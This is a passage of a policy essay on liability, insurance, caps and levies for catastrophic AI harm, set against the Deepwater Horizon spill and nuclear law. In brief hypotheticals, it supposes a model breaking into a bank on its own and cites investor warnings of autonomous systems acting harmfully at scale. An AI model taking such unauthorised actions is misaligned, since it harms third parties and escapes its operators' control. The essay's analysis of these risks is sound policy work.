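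Friedman proposes making rival developers cover what the responsible one cannot pay, but the rivals might be in trouble at the same time. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in the documents for its share sale, warned investors about a serious safety incident involving any company's frontier AI, even if its own models had not caused the harm. The rivals would have to pay when investors were least willing to fund any of them.

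### Tracing the harm to a model

Nobody disputed that the oil came from the Macondo well, and the government's estimate of how much had escaped was only about one and a half times BP's.

Regulators can also judge the danger of an oil facility from things they can see or measure. Under the statute (govinfo, *Title 33—Navigation and Navigable Waters*), the President may set a lower liability limit for a class of onshore facilities after considering their storage capacity, how much oil passes through them, the type of oil, their spill record and how close they are to sensitive places. SB 3444 identifies dangerous models only by the amount or cost of the computing used to train them, and neither figure shows what a model can do or who is using it.

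The Substack writer aashishreddy thinks causation will be a serious obstacle to liability for AI. After a reactor accident, investigators can trace radiation from the plant to the people it harmed. If a model contributes to a biological attack, several people may have acted between its answer and the first infection. The attackers may also have consulted textbooks or other models, and might have succeeded without any of them.

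Weil and Arnold (2025), in their comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, are more optimistic. They expect that people will generally be able to trace harm from AI to a particular system, and so to the companies that trained and deployed it. They contrast this with climate change, where emissions from countless sources mix in the air and nobody can trace a flood to one power station.

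Both views can be right about different accidents. If a model running on its developer's own servers broke into a bank, the developer would probably have records of what it did. If somebody downloaded a model, changed it and ran it on a private computer, there might be no records. Weil and Arnold's argument is therefore strongest for closed models that act on their own, and weakest for open models that people misuse.

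One remedy aashishreddy suggests is a legal presumption, under which a court would assume causation in defined circumstances unless the developer proved otherwise. This would resolve claims faster but less accurately, much as the formula in BP's 2012 settlement did by sparing businesses from proving their losses individually. It would work only if victims could identify the model, so aashishreddy also wants rules that let investigators reconstruct what happened.

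### Losses in many places at once

The oil from Macondo reached more than 1,300 miles of shoreline, but it all came from one well, and the spill ended when engineers closed it. Thousands of organisations may use the same AI model at once, so a single hidden fault could harm many of them in one day. Ortutay reported that Anthropic told investors increasingly autonomous systems might take harmful actions "independently and at scale".

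Whether AI failures are independent matters a great deal for insurance. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance in any year of a $10 million loss from an AI failure. Their combined expected loss is $100 million a year. If the failures are independent, about ten companies will have one in a typical year, and total losses will usually be between $40 million and $160 million. If all 1,000 use the same model and the fault is in the model, there will be no losses in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion of losses in the other year. The expected loss is still $100 million a year, but an insurer that collected only that much in annual premiums would be ruined when the fault appeared, unless it had huge reserves or had bought cover elsewhere.

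Nuclear insurers can send engineers to look for faults that reactors share, and they did so extensively, according to aashishreddy. They had stable designs, known ways for a reactor to fail and records of earlier incidents. AI models, by contrast, change every few months, and insurers have no past AI catastrophes from which to calculate the odds. Anthropic itself warned that a catastrophic incident could cause losses beyond insurers' capacity or expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). The warning suggests that the company's lawyers would not count on insurance to pay for a catastrophe, though it is not a forecast, because a company selling shares has a legal reason to list every danger it can think of.

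### Losses beyond any company's means

Friedman's benchmark for the worst case is the estimated $16 trillion that Covid-19 cost the United States, about 246 times what the spill cost BP. Even after its record share sale, Anthropic was worth about a ninth of that $16 trillion. Its first-day value and OpenAI's November valuation total about $3 trillion, which would cover less than a fifth of the loss even if it could all be turned into cash.

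The comparison is useful for testing the limits of a liability scheme, but it's a poor basis for choosing one, because most accidents will be far smaller. Liability gives a developer worth more than $1 trillion a reason to prevent a $5 billion accident, because it has a lot to lose. A loss on the scale of the pandemic would be more than even that developer could pay.

Someone else would then have to bear the rest. The oil industry at least had the Fund, although its $1 billion limit was far below BP's damages of up to $45.5 billion. American law has no equivalent fund for AI.

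A levy on developers would fill the gap slowly. At their rates of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI together would take in about $108 billion a year, so a 1% levy would raise about $1.1 billion. Collecting the $45.5 billion would take about 42 years, and collecting enough for another Katrina would take 116. Both companies' revenues had grown by nearly half in a single quarter, so it would take less time if that growth continued, but a catastrophe could still happen before enough had been collected. Weil and Arnold object to a tax based on how dangerous each developer is, because nobody can measure that beforehand. A flat levy on revenue avoids this problem, but a careful developer would pay as much as a reckless one with the same revenue.

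For losses on the scale of an engineered pandemic, aashishreddy sees no alternative to a government guarantee. Taxpayers would probably pay anyway, as they did at Fukushima. Giving the guarantee beforehand would at least let the government demand something in return, such as inspections or a fee. The disadvantage is that investors would know the public was bearing the largest risks.

### What a cap on AI liability could buy

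The best argument for a cap is that developers might accept strict liability and carry substantial insurance in exchange for one. Victims would no longer have to prove carelessness in a field with few settled standards, and insurers would have a reason to inspect developers before anything went wrong.

The nuclear industry gives this argument some support. According to aashishreddy, shared liability was part of the reason reactor owners set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which they police one another's safety. Friedman thinks AI developers might likewise respond to shared liability by forming a mutual insurer, as many large American law firms have done despite competing for clients. But one law firm's mistake rarely means the others have made it too. A mutual of only a few AI developers, all using similar methods, would spread its risk much less well.

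Kierans and colleagues propose that a federal body certify developers that document their safety work thoroughly. They cite the Price-Anderson Act, which caps nuclear liability, as an example of how a cap can encourage companies to adopt rigorous standards voluntarily. They also recognise that this cap limits what victims can recover but not the harm an accident can do.

Weil and Arnold argue that insurance is useful only if the insured party can be held liable. A developer that expects never to pay for some kind of harm has no reason to insure against it. If the law forces it to buy a policy anyway, the premium will not reflect the danger. They make this argument against liability shields and similar gaps, but it applies equally to losses above a cap. Under a low cap, an insurer would reduce the premium only slightly for a precaution against a very large accident. A cap as high as Trout's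 $200 billion would largely avoid the problem if someone could actually pay that much.

They also think the case for liability is strongest for extreme risks and for harm to people who never dealt with the developer. Unlike customers, bystanders cannot negotiate over who bears a risk. Lawsuits over extreme harm would also be rare and easy to recognise, so they are less likely to overwhelm the industry than lawsuits over everyday mistakes. If this is right, a shield that applies only to catastrophes, like the one in SB 3444, removes liability where it would be most useful.

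### Harm that no payment can repair

Money could replace a Gulf hotel's lost income, but it could do little for the families of the eleven men who died. With AI, far more of the harm could be irreparable. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Extinction, the worst of those risks, would leave no court to award damages and nobody to receive them.

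The threat of damages is also unlikely to do much to prevent such a disaster. Friedman reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of an AI catastrophe that threatens human extinction at between 10% and 25%. A person who believes that and still builds the technology is already risking much more than his company's money. Friedman also quotes Elon Musk, who runs the developer xAI, as saying he held back on AI and humanoid robots because he didn't want "to make Terminator real", but decided to go ahead because others were doing it. The threat of larger damages would not remove that competitive pressure unless every developer faced it.

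Liability might still help indirectly. A developer that improves its security to avoid a $5 billion theft also makes it harder for someone to steal a model and build a weapon with it. But precautions that help only against the very worst outcomes would barely reduce the damages the company expects to pay, so a government that wants those precautions would have to rely on rules that apply before the harm occurs.

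Rules have their own weaknesses. Friedman points out that a regulation covering only models above a certain size could miss smaller models that later become just as dangerous. Weil and Arnold add that regulators must choose specific precautions before anyone knows which ones work, whereas liability leaves that choice to the companies. Rules can also become a formality. Kierans and colleagues cite research finding that, before the Fukushima accident, Japan's nuclear governance system encouraged people to overlook "uncomfortable knowledge" while complying with formal procedures.

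Weil and Arnold want both. Safety tests and audits give victims evidence they would otherwise struggle to get, and a developer that followed good practice can use the same records to show that it took reasonable care, without a liability shield. Illinois's yearly audits may supply some of that evidence, but injured people would have to bring claims under ordinary law and would still need to show that the developer's model caused their loss.
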